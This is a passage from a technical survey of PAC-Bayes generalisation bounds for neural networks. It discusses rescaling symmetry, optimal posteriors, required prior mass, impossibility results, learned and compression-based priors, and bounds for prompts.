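The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can make the KL divergence even larger. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give an example with one hidden unit and two weights, w₁ and w₂. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a standard deviation equal to the size of each weight. Multiplying w₁ and its noise by α, and dividing w₂ and its noise by α, leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. If both weights are 1 before rescaling and the prior's variance is 1, the KL divergence is α² + 1/α² − 1, which is 1 nat at α = 1 and about 99 nats at α = 10. Rescaling the prior in the same way would leave the KL divergence unchanged, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out for Catoni's bound.

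We can use the symmetry by choosing the rescaling that gives the smallest KL divergence. The bound needs no correction for this data-dependent choice, because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once and all the rescaled posteriors describe the same random predictor. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the best rescaling is unique and that adjusting one hidden unit at a time by an exact formula converges to it.

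They tried this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. It typically cut the KL divergence by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. Halving the 2.4 in the table would give 1.2, which is still above 1, so rescaling accounts for only part of the problem. The KL divergence between the two distributions over functions is never larger than the one between distributions over weights, and it may be much smaller. But Rouchouse and colleagues found that even a simpler rescaling-invariant version is intractable in general for Gaussians.

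### The best bound for a given prior

All of these figures depend on Q being Gaussian. Picard-Weibel and colleagues allow any posterior, and prove that the best possible bound for a given prior P depends only on how the training loss is distributed over networks drawn from P.

The theorem covers every bound that depends on Q only through its average training loss Q[L] and a divergence of the form P[D(q/p)], where D is convex and a larger divergence never improves the bound. The KL divergence has this form, with D(x) = x ln x, so the theorem applies to all three forms of the bound used here. It does not apply to some other PAC-Bayes bounds, such as those that use the variance of the losses.

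The proof takes any posterior and improves it:

1. Group the networks by their training loss.
2. Within each group, replace the density ratio q/p by its average under P. Each group keeps its total probability, so Q[L] stays the same.
3. Since D is convex, Jensen's inequality says that this averaging cannot increase the divergence. The new bound is therefore at least as good.
4. In the new posterior, q/p depends only on the training loss. We can now compute both Q[L] and the divergence from the distribution of losses under P.

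For example, let P be uniform over four networks, two of which have zero training error. A posterior that gives these two probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence from P of 1.06 nats. Giving them 0.5 each keeps the training error at zero and lowers the divergence to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The result also follows directly from Catoni's bound, because its minimum contains −λ ln P[exp(−L/λ)], where P[·] is the average over networks drawn from the prior.

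Extra weights loosen the bound when they make low-loss networks rarer under the prior, not simply by raising the dimension. The best posterior shifts probability from high losses to low ones, so its KL divergence from the prior equals the divergence between two distributions of the loss, a single number, however many weights the network has.

The theorem also implies that the best bound is the same whether the low-loss weights form one wide basin or thousands of narrow ones, provided their total prior probability at each level of loss is the same. The shape of a particular minimum, including its flatness, matters only when we restrict Q, for example to a Gaussian around that minimum.

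### Random labels and prior mass

The random-label argument against capacity bounds applies here too. On a ten-class dataset with random labels, a valid bound on test error must be at least 90%. If the distribution of training losses under the prior is the same for the true labels, the best bound is also the same, so it is at least 90% for the true labels too. Even if the prior P is only a device in the proof, it can give a useful bound only if it contains information about the task, so that it favours networks that fit the true labels over networks that fit noise.

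An extreme case is a prior that labels each training image independently at random. The number of errors then has the same distribution whatever the labels are. Reaching training error r requires a KL divergence of n·kl(r||0.9) nats from this prior. Putting this into the Langford-Seeger form gives a bound of 90%, the error rate of guessing, for any r below 0.9.

To see how much prior mass a good bound needs, note that restricting P to a set of networks with prior probability p costs ln(1/p) nats. At the best temperature, a guarantee of G from Catoni's bound leaves room for at most 2G²n − ln(1/δ) nats. Networks with almost no training errors therefore need a prior probability of about exp(−2G²n)/δ. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a version that allows for some errors. For any α between 0 and 1, the prior must give a probability of at least

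α exp(−2G²n)/δ

to networks with a training error of at most G/(1 − α).

They apply this to a guarantee of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035. With α = 0.1, the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on networks with a training error below 1.65% (the formula gives 1.67%). Their numerical calculation requires ten times as much mass, on networks with an error below 1%. No prior can bring Catoni's bound below about 0.53% here, because the terms that do not involve the prior add up to that much.

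A probability of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² sounds easy to reach, so Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare it with three simple priors for MNIST:

| Prior | Mass on predictors with under 1.65% error |
|---|---|
| Labels every image independently at random | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Sorts the images perfectly into ten classes, then assigns the ten labels in a random order | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sorts the images perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two per class, then labels each cluster at random | at most 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |

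Only the second prior has enough mass. The third fails even though it has already done most of the work of classification.

However, the threshold depends heavily on the choice of bound. For the prior with 20 clusters, the perfect predictor has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which gives a KL term of 46 nats. The best Catoni bound is then 2.0%, but the Langford-Seeger bound is 0.09%. With the Langford-Seeger form, a prior mass of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on networks with no training errors is enough for a 1.5% guarantee. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would have looser requirements. So the figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² mostly reflects the slow rate of Catoni's bound. The theorem still holds for the Langford-Seeger form, and the prior that labels images independently fails under both bounds.

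Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the usual priors for neural networks put enough mass on good networks. If we draw the weights of a fully connected network from suitably scaled Gaussians and let its width grow without limit, its outputs follow a Gaussian process. The kernel of this process specifies how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated. As the number of layers also grows, the kernel becomes trivial, and the output no longer responds usefully to differences between inputs. Networks drawn from such a prior have almost no chance of classifying images well, so the bound is loose or vacuous. However, this result concerns a limit, and it does not establish how much mass a Gaussian prior gives to good networks at the widths and depths that people use.

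### A learnable class that PAC-Bayes cannot certify

Prior mass also determines whether a whole class of predictors has a learning algorithm whose KL divergence from a fixed prior grows more slowly than the number of examples on every problem that the class can solve perfectly. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) shows that such an algorithm exists exactly when, for some prior and some polynomial q, a predictor drawn from the prior has probability at least 1/q(n) of fitting any given sample of n examples that the class can fit perfectly. If this condition holds, the algorithm can draw predictors from the prior until one fits the sample, which gives a KL divergence of at most ln q(n).

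Thresholds on a line do not meet this condition. On the points 1, 2, ..., M, the threshold classifier h_k labels the points up to k as −1 and the rest as +1. If the sample contains k with label −1 and k + 1 with label +1, then h_k is the only threshold that fits. When M is large, any prior over thresholds gives some values of k a tiny probability.

Thresholds are nevertheless easy to learn. Any algorithm that outputs a threshold consistent with its sample needs fewer than 50 examples to get an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large M is. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot explain this, even when the prior is chosen with knowledge of the data distribution.

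A simple learner sees 50 examples drawn uniformly from the M points, with labels that switch from −1 to +1 at the midpoint, and outputs the threshold at the largest negative example. Its average error is about 2%. The output varies over roughly M/50 positions, so the average KL divergence from the oracle prior is about 1 + ln(M/50). For a million points this is 10.9 nats, which gives a Langford-Seeger bound of 28% on the error at zero training error and δ = 0.05. For 10¹⁰⁰ points it is 227 nats and the bound is 99%, although the true error is still about 2%.

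Rounding the output to one of a hundred evenly spaced thresholds would solve the problem for this learner, but only because we know the points are evenly spread. If nearly all the data fell between two neighbouring thresholds, the rounded classifier could be badly wrong. Livni and Moran show that for every algorithm there is some distribution on which either the bound is uninformative or the classifier is inaccurate.

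In this setting, the labels always agree with some threshold, and the learner has no advance information about the distribution. Its output Q can be any distribution over classifiers, including ones that are not thresholds. For any learner, any sample size n and any number K, however large, there is a distribution D on the whole numbers such that, for every prior P, even one that depends on D, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either KL(Q||P) is greater than K or the population risk of Q is above 1/4.

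The proof has four main steps:

1. **Find points on which the learner behaves regularly.** Ramsey theory says that a large enough structure always contains a sizeable regular part. Here it provides a large set of points on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training points and their labels. The probability that Q labels a new point x as +1 then depends only on how many training points lie to its left.
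2. **Choose the hard distribution.** Draw points uniformly from this set and switch the labels at its midpoint.
3. **Find a jump.** A learner with a low error must label points on the far left as −1 and points on the far right as +1. Its prediction can change only at the n training points, so at one of them the probability of +1 must jump by an amount of order 1/n.
4. **Move the jump.** Keep the other training points fixed and slide this one through the gap between its neighbours. The jump moves with it, so each position gives a noticeably different Q. No single P can be close to all of them, and the KL divergence for a typical position grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of positions.

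The hard distribution has to depend on the learner. If we know the distribution of the points in advance, but not their labels, about 1/ε thresholds are enough to approximate all the others to within ε/2. With a uniform prior over these thresholds, the KL term is only about ln(1/ε) nats, and the PAC-Bayes bound works well. The result therefore does not rule out bounds that use knowledge of the distribution, provided that the learner can use this knowledge as well as the prior.

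More generally, a class has an algorithm with a small KL divergence from a distribution-dependent prior exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. The survey of results by Moran and colleagues includes this equivalence, and *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) gives a related treatment. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the dimension is infinite because the adversary can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold.

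Livni and Moran also note that nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, learns thresholds quickly. No algorithm with a good PAC-Bayes guarantee can learn as quickly on every distribution labelled by a threshold.

Livni and Moran describe their theorem's weak dependence on the size of the domain as perhaps its biggest caveat. Their lower bound applies the logarithm n times to the domain size M, where n is the number of examples. For M = 2³², the number of values that a 32-bit number can take, the natural logarithm falls below 1 after four applications, so with 50 examples the theorem gives no useful bound. The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot explain all learning, but it is not the reason that bounds for MNIST networks are vacuous.

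Changing the type of prior also avoids the result. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) pair each of the n training examples with an imaginary second example from the same distribution. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, but not on which member of each pair was used for training. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. With this type of prior, a suitable learner for the class has a KL divergence of at most V ln(2n). Thresholds have V = 1, so with 50 training examples the divergence is at most 4.6 nats for any M.

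### No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers generalisation bounds of every kind. A bound is tight if it is close to the population risk with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The paper first considers bounds computable from the training sample and the learned predictor alone.

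Their theorem assumes that the class of predictors has a VC dimension V of at least 2n, where n is the number of training examples. Large networks easily meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a two-layer network with about 241,000 weights that can fit any two-class labels on 120,000 MNIST-sized images, twice as many as the training set contains. Under this assumption, no estimate of the population error can be reliably accurate to better than about 12.5 percentage points across all algorithms and distributions.

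The proof takes V points that the class can label in every way, assigns them random labels, and draws n training examples from them.

- In the first situation, the algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it. Its population error is zero.
- In the second, the algorithm outputs a random labelling that agrees with the training sample. It is wrong on about half of the points it has not seen, so its population error is at least about (V − n)/(2V), or 25% when V = 2n.

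In both cases, someone who sees only the sample and the output sees a random labelling that fits the sample, so no calculation from the sample and output can distinguish the cases. Because the cases differ by 25 points, any estimate must be wrong by at least 12.5 points in one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the second case, which makes it loose in the first.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to many PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures, but they say this is open to debate. One possible objection, that sharpness depends on the weights whereas the theorem is about functions, fails if both algorithms store a given function with the same weights, because the sharpness is then the same too. A stronger objection is that nobody trains networks with either algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues agree that sharpness might still estimate the error well if we consider only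 SGD from a random initialisation.

They also study bounds that may use a full description of the algorithm, and find a trade-off. Suppose there are two families of distributions whose training samples are hard to tell apart, and no algorithm can learn both. An algorithm that does well on the first family will do badly on many problems from the second, after seeing samples that look much the same, so a bound based on the algorithm and the sample cannot reliably separate its successes from its failures.

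The main example from Gastpar and colleagues uses functions that multiply each input digit by a fixed coefficient, add the results and take the remainder after division by a prime q. Any two of these functions agree on exactly 1/q of all inputs, so a learner that outputs one of them has an error of either 0 or 1 − 1/q. Gastpar and colleagues consider learners that prefer a particular subset of these functions and have fewer training examples than input digits. For q = 11, any estimate of the error is off by at least 0.45 with a probability above 0.4, so no estimate does much better than choosing between 0 and 0.91 at random.

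Neural networks can represent such functions for q = 2, and SGD can learn some of them with specially designed architectures. These functions are very different from image classification because changing a single coefficient changes the label on most inputs. The theorem rules out a tight bound that covers every distribution, including those labelled by these functions, but it still allows one for SGD on natural images if we can state what distinguishes natural images from other data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that future bounds include an assumption about the data or the algorithm.

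In a later paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that an algorithm has a tight bound if its loss changes little when we remove several training examples. This stability should help because we could train without those examples and then use them as a test set. They also prove that certain preferences among the functions that fit the data make an algorithm too unstable for any tight bound. It remains an open question whether a single property separates the algorithms that have tight bounds from those that do not.

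### Loose bounds and bounds that do not follow the error

The dimension arithmetic shows only that a bound can be loose, and a loose bound can still follow the error. Suppose two networks each have a million weights and s²/s0² = 0.1, with distance terms of 50,000 and 100,000 nats. Their square-root bounds at zero training error are 2.50 and 2.58. Both bounds are vacuous, but they still rank the networks by distance from w0, because the large dimension term is the same for both. The ranking is correct if the network further from w0 also generalises worse.

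The threshold example also shows that the bound can be loose. As the number of points, M, grows, the bound rises from 28% to 99% while the error stays at 2%, so the bound does not track the error across problems of different sizes. But for a fixed M, the bound can still fall as the learner gets more examples, just as the error does.

Fully optimising the posterior gives the tightest bound for a given prior, but that bound can't be used to rank networks trained on the same data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that it depends only on the prior and the training data. If we train the same architecture twice on the same data, once with small batches and once with large ones, and use the same prior, the best bound is the same for both runs, even if one network has twice the test error of the other. To compare the two networks, we have to choose a separate posterior for each, usually a Gaussian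 centred on its weights, and accept a looser bound.

The first theorem of Gastpar and colleagues shows that an estimate can fail both to match the error and to identify the better predictor. In their two situations, the estimate has the same distribution of values whether the error is zero or 25%. The result requires algorithms that nobody uses and labels unrelated to the inputs. For networks trained by SGD on real data, we have to measure how closely a bound or a sharpness value follows the test error.

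## Priors that give non-vacuous bounds, and what those bounds explain

Every non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a large network needs a prior that gives reasonable probability to networks similar to the trained one. Researchers have obtained such bounds either by placing the prior near the weights that training will reach or by choosing a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. But many of these bounds apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network instead of the one SGD produced, and researchers disagree about whether the tightest bounds explain generalisation.

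### Centring the prior on the initial weights

The simplest remedy is to centre a Gaussian prior on the random initial weights w0 instead of on zero. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017 for fully connected ReLU networks. They used 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and computed each bound in four steps:

1. Train the network with SGD from w0 until its training error is almost zero.
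2. Set P = N(w0, s0²I), and let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
3. Minimise the square-root form of the bound by gradient descent, adjusting the centre and variances of Q as well as s0². Logistic loss stands in for the training error, which has no useful gradient.
4. Round s0² to a value on a list fixed in advance, estimate the training error of Q from 150,000 random draws, and invert the Langford-Seeger form.

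Each bound holds with probability 96.5%. These are the results for four of the seven networks:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Training error of Q | Test error of Q | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
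| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

For the first network, the KL divergence and the small logarithmic terms total 0.094 nats per example. The Langford-Seeger form then gives a bound of 16.1%, while the square-root form would have given 24.5%. The bound also distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, which no bound based on the architecture alone can do. It is less good at distinguishing among the networks trained on true labels. Of these, the network with the lowest bound had the joint-highest test error after SGD, although test errors differed by at most half a percentage point.

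The guarantee covers the random predictor Q, which makes errors on nearly 3% of the training images, and not the SGD network, which makes almost no errors on them. The centre of Q also moved during step 3, and Dziugaite and Roy say they needed this movement to get bounds this tight. The SGD weights remained well within the typical noise of Q for true labels, but the centre moved much further for random labels.

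Authors disagree about whether this prior is data-dependent. Picard-Weibel and colleagues say it is, because its variance is chosen using the training sample, through a union bound. Dziugaite and colleagues say the same prior has no access to data. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Neither the prior's centre nor the list of possible variances depends on the sample, and the bound includes a penalty for choosing from the list. At s0² = e^(−6), where the optimisation started, that penalty is about 12 nats, compared with a KL divergence of over 5,000.

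Dziugaite and Roy moved the centre to w0 because of the network's symmetries. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. A prior centred on zero gives them all the same density. If Q covers only one, its KL divergence can be larger than necessary by up to ln(600!), or about 3,200 nats. Spreading Q over all the arrangements is intractable, but random initialisation already favours one of them and SGD is unlikely to undo this.

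The initial weights are also far from zero, with a squared length of about 580 in the smallest network in the table. If the prior were centred on zero with s0² = e^(−6), the distance to the initial weights would add almost 118,000 nats to the KL divergence before any training. That is more than 20 times the whole KL divergence in the first row. A wider prior would reduce this term, but unless Q were also wider, being narrower than the prior would add to its KL divergence.

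### How much flatness contributes to these bounds

Dziugaite and Roy changed several things at once, so their results do not tell us how much flatness contributed. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, separated the changes. He kept Q centred on the trained weights and compared three choices:

- a prior centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight in both P and Q
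- the same variances, with the prior centred on w0
- a prior centred on w0, with a separately optimised variance for each weight in Q

On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to w0 made the bounds non-vacuous. Optimising the variances then brought little or no further improvement. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous, even when Pitas merged the ten classes into two.

Most of the improvement therefore came from measuring distance from a better starting point. The separate variances, which were meant to exploit the loss being flatter with respect to some weights than others, added almost nothing. Flatness still matters in the simpler bound, though. When P and Q have the same variance s², the KL divergence is ‖w − w0‖²/(2s²). At a flatter minimum, s² can be larger before the training error rises, which makes the KL divergence smaller for the same distance.

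Separate variances also cannot capture flatness along combinations of weights. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the flat direction at (1, 1) raises one weight while lowering the other. Changing either weight alone raises the loss, so independent noise has to be small in both. When Pitas used an approximation to the curvature that includes correlations between weights, the bounds improved significantly for predictors with low to medium training error. His analysis also suggested that the standard optimisation had not found the best separate variances. So the experiment gives little support to the view that flatness in individual weights makes these bounds work, but it leaves open how much flatness in combinations of weights could contribute.

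Pitas also explains that the centre of Q has to stay fixed in such a test, because if we move it and then measure how much noise the network tolerates, we are measuring the flatness of a different minimum. The 2017 bounds moved the centre, so they do not directly measure flatness at the SGD solution.

### Entropy-SGD and private priors

Entropy-SGD centres the prior on the trained weights, so the prior depends on the whole sample. Dziugaite and Roy, in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, found that without a correction for this dependence, the bound fails in practice as well as in theory. When its noise is set low, Entropy-SGD fits randomly labelled MNIST images just as SGD does.

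They repaired the bound with differential privacy, where the parameter η limits the influence of any one training example. Their variant, Entropy-SGLD, adds noise to every update of the centre, which makes the centre approximately private if the process runs long enough. Their settings gave η = 8/√n, or about 0.033 for 60,000 examples. The correction to the KL divergence is then 2nη², or 128 nats, which adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the bound at zero training error.

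On two-class MNIST with a convolutional network, the bounds were roughly 3% and the test error was about 2%. The method did not fit random labels even after thousands of epochs. The guarantee again covers a random predictor, here one drawn from the Gibbs posterior around the private centre.

This remedy has two drawbacks. First, the bound assumes that the noisy process has converged, which nobody can check for a real network. Incomplete convergence would raise the true bound by an unknown amount, so Dziugaite and Roy describe their figures as optimistic. They saw almost no cases where the error exceeded the bound, which is reassuring but does not show how much incomplete convergence would add to it.

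Second, the noise makes the network less accurate. The test error on MNIST was 3 to 8%, five to ten times that of the best networks. Less noise would improve accuracy. Ordinary Entropy-SGD did well on true labels and avoided overfitting random ones at a noise setting of 0.01. The private version used about 0.09. But at 0.01 the privacy formula gives η ≈ 2.7 and a correction of about 850,000 nats. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that differential privacy may be too strict a form of stability for this purpose.

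### Learning the prior from part of the data

Splitting the sample avoids both the privacy noise and the assumption of convergence. Dziugaite and colleagues use the first fraction α of the examples to choose the prior's centre, and compute the bound on the rest:

1. Run SGD from w0 once through the first αn examples and save the weights.
2. Continue from the saved weights on those αn examples only. The result is the prior's centre, w_α.
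3. Go back to the saved weights and continue on all n examples. The result is the centre of Q.
4. Compute the training error and the bound on the remaining (1 − α)n examples.

The two runs share their first steps because early steps have an unusually large effect on where SGD ends. With fixed variances, the bound depends on the squared distance between the two centres, divided by (1 − α)n. The best α depends on the problem. In an artificial problem that Dziugaite and colleagues built to favour this approach, a prior that used the first 24 of 100 training examples gave a bound of about 15%, while even the oracle prior gave a vacuous bound.

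For real networks, they kept Q centred on the SGD weights. Their best MNIST bound was about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. The bounds became looser when SGD continued to a lower training error, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways that the first part of the data does not predict. They also computed the bounds using the best prior variance for every weight, which makes them invalid but shows the largest possible gain. At the best values of α, the bounds hardly improved, which fits what Pitas found for separate variances in Q.

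Training Q to minimise the bound, instead of centring it on the SGD solution, made the bounds much tighter. For a fully connected MNIST network, a prior centred on w0 gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%, while a prior learned from 70% of the data gave a test error of 2.2% and a bound of 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, the best Q for a 20-layer residual network had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. Ordinary SGD training of the same architecture gave an error of around 16%, so the guarantee covers a predictor that was trained differently and is somewhat less accurate.

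The MNIST baseline is disputed. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári reported a test error of 1.4% and a bound of 2.3% for the same architecture with a prior centred on the initial weights. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce these figures, even after corresponding with the authors. If the figures are right, learning the prior from data matters much less for this network than the comparison suggests.

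In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a learned prior and minimised the bound directly. This gave bounds of 1.55% for a convolutional network on MNIST and 16.7% for a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* later improved on these results, again by splitting the data. All of these bounds apply to random predictors.

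### Whether a learned prior explains generalisation

A learned prior can already be a good classifier. Suppose we train a network on half the data, place a narrow prior around it, and then barely change it. The KL divergence will be small, so the bound will be tight if the network does well on the other half of the data, which we could have checked with an ordinary test set.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. They took 14 results by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and asked what guarantee one would get by stopping at the prior's centre and treating the remaining data as a test set. This simpler bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. Four of the comparisons are:

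| Dataset and network | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half the data for the prior | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of the data for the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |

Electricity was the one exception. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that the best possible bound depends only on how the prior distributes its probability over training losses, and they conclude that PAC-Bayes in this form "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". A learned prior gives low losses a high probability because the network behind it already generalises, and the theorem does not explain why that network generalises.

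In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to their own bounds with learned priors. They found that the KL divergence often falls almost to zero, because nearly all the learning has moved into the prior. The bound is then little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to a validation set. With 15,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, that inequality adds one percentage point to the validation error, regardless of the network or how it was trained.

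Dziugaite and colleagues had already replied to part of this objection. Their posterior Q depends on the whole sample, while a network with a test-set bound never trains on the test data. They also argue that a test-set bound cannot explain generalisation because "it simply reports that generalization has occurred". Their own bound depends on how well part of the data predicts the final weights, which is a form of stability that one can study. In their experiments, they added fresh data to better estimate the ideal centre for the prior, but by α = 0.4 this no longer brought the prior any closer to the final weights. They say that their goal is to understand SGD, and that anyone who only wanted a tight guarantee should use a test set.

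This reply is right that a test-set bound does not measure how far the remaining examples move the weights. But stability explains only the second part of training. If the network at w_α already has a low error on new data, stability explains why further training does not undo this, but we still do not know how the error became low. Stability has even less to explain for the bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, because in almost every case the network at the prior's centre already has a guarantee at least as good.

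A useful check is therefore to compare a data-dependent PAC-Bayes bound with a test-set bound for the prior alone. If the PAC-Bayes bound is no better, the theorem has added nothing to the guarantee. The theorem could still help us understand the step from P to Q, but we would need to examine the KL divergence as well as the final percentage.

### Priors that favour compressible networks

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a bound should account for everything the network learned from the sample, which requires a prior chosen without using that sample. Their prior gives a network a probability of roughly 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in its shortest description. Nobody can compute b in general, but the length of any compressed file that encodes the network is an upper limit on it. If the file has c bits, the KL divergence is at most c ln 2 + 2 ln c, where the second term allows for recording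 the file's length.

The difficulty is to find a network that fits the data and has a short file. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw w0 and a tall matrix A at random. Both can be regenerated from a fixed random seed, so they take up no space in the file.
2. Train only k numbers v, and set the network's weights to w0 + Av. The network still has d weights, but they can only move in k directions.
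3. Round each entry of v to one of a few levels, and train the levels together with v.
4. Compress the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels.

Lotfi and colleagues also search over k and the number of levels, and include these choices in the file. For their best MNIST bound, the file is 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,100 bits. This gives a KL divergence of about 2,200 nats, or 0.036 nats per training example. The posterior puts all its probability on one network, and the KL divergence stays finite without noise because the compressed networks form a discrete set.

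Their bounds improved on earlier ones for every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Earlier best, data-independent prior | Lotfi and colleagues, data-independent prior | Lotfi and colleagues, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

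The bounds in the third column are far above the error of good networks, especially on the harder datasets. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless consider them more informative than the much tighter bounds in the last column. To support this, they changed the data or the model and checked whether the bound moved in the right direction.

One experiment compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compressed better and its bound was lower, in line with its better generalisation. When the pixels were rearranged, destroying the local patterns that convolutions exploit, the convolutional network became harder to compress and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every value of k, because a network with small k could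 not fit the labels and one with large k had a file larger than the training data.

They also compared SGD with gradient descent on the full training set, which has no noise from random batches. On MNIST, the best bounds were 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% with full-batch training. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, they were 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with full-batch training. So the noise in SGD does not seem necessary for finding compressible networks that fit the data. This is a problem for any account in which that noise is the main reason for good generalisation, although similar bounds do not guarantee similar test error.

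Pre-training can make the files shorter. If we replace w0 with weights learned on a different dataset, the file only needs to encode the changes from those weights. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The prior is still independent of the CIFAR-10 sample, but the bound accounts only for the adaptation to CIFAR-10, not for what the network learned from ImageNet. A prior learned from part of the data has a similar limitation.

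Flatness matters less in compression bounds than in the Gaussian bounds, because Q has no noise and the bound has no curvature term. A flat minimum can still help by allowing coarser rounding, as in the original description-length argument, but restricting the weights to k directions can shorten the compressed file a great deal even if the minimum is sharp in those directions. A compression bound is therefore evidence that simple solutions generalise, but only indirect evidence about flat ones.

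The approach also fails to explain why larger models tend to generalise better, which is one of the main facts about large networks. Lotfi and colleagues found that their bounds favour models with fewer weights, though they suggest that better compression might reverse this. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the bounds are tight and that they use a data-independent prior, but argue that the explanation comes from the idea of compression and not from PAC-Bayes. That is fair, since the theorem would work with any other code. However, the theorem does turn the idea into a numerical bound that could have been vacuous, as it was for shuffled labels.

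### From the compressed network to the original

A compression bound applies to the compressed network, which may differ considerably from one trained in the usual way. Pitas calls this a significant drawback of the earlier compression bounds by Zhou and colleagues. A good bound for the compressed network shows that the architecture can represent a simple solution and that a suitable procedure can find it, but not whether ordinary SGD finds a similar one.

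One way to bridge the gap is to use the compressed network as a surrogate. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) pursues generalisation bounds through surrogates that are easier to certify. The original network can be wrong on an example only if the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. For classification error this gives

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

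We can estimate the rate of disagreement from new examples without labels, since we only compare the surrogate's predictions with the original network's. If the surrogate has an error bound of 11.6% and disagrees with the original on at most 5% of new images, the original has an error of at most 16.6%. This method requires new data and is useful only if the surrogate usually agrees with the original.

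Than and Phan (2025) aim to give non-vacuous bounds for the original trained networks, without compressing or otherwise altering them. This answers the complaint that the guarantee applies to a different network from the one that was trained. Their bounds are still subject to the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues, which rules out a bound that is tight for every algorithm and every distribution.

### Prompts, adaptors and model judges

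Language models can have billions of weights, so researchers often compute the bound over a small set of adapted weights and treat the rest as fixed. The fixed weights can be part of the prior without adding to the bound's complexity term, provided they do not depend on the sample used for the bound.

The smallest change is to the prompt, the text that instructs the model. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, so we can apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the choice of prompt and keep the weights fixed. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can still give a vacuous bound, particularly with few examples. For instance, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a uniform prior, the KL term for a 50-token prompt is 576 nats. If that prompt makes no errors on 200 labelled examples,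 the Langford-Seeger bound on its true error rate at δ = 0.05 is 95%.

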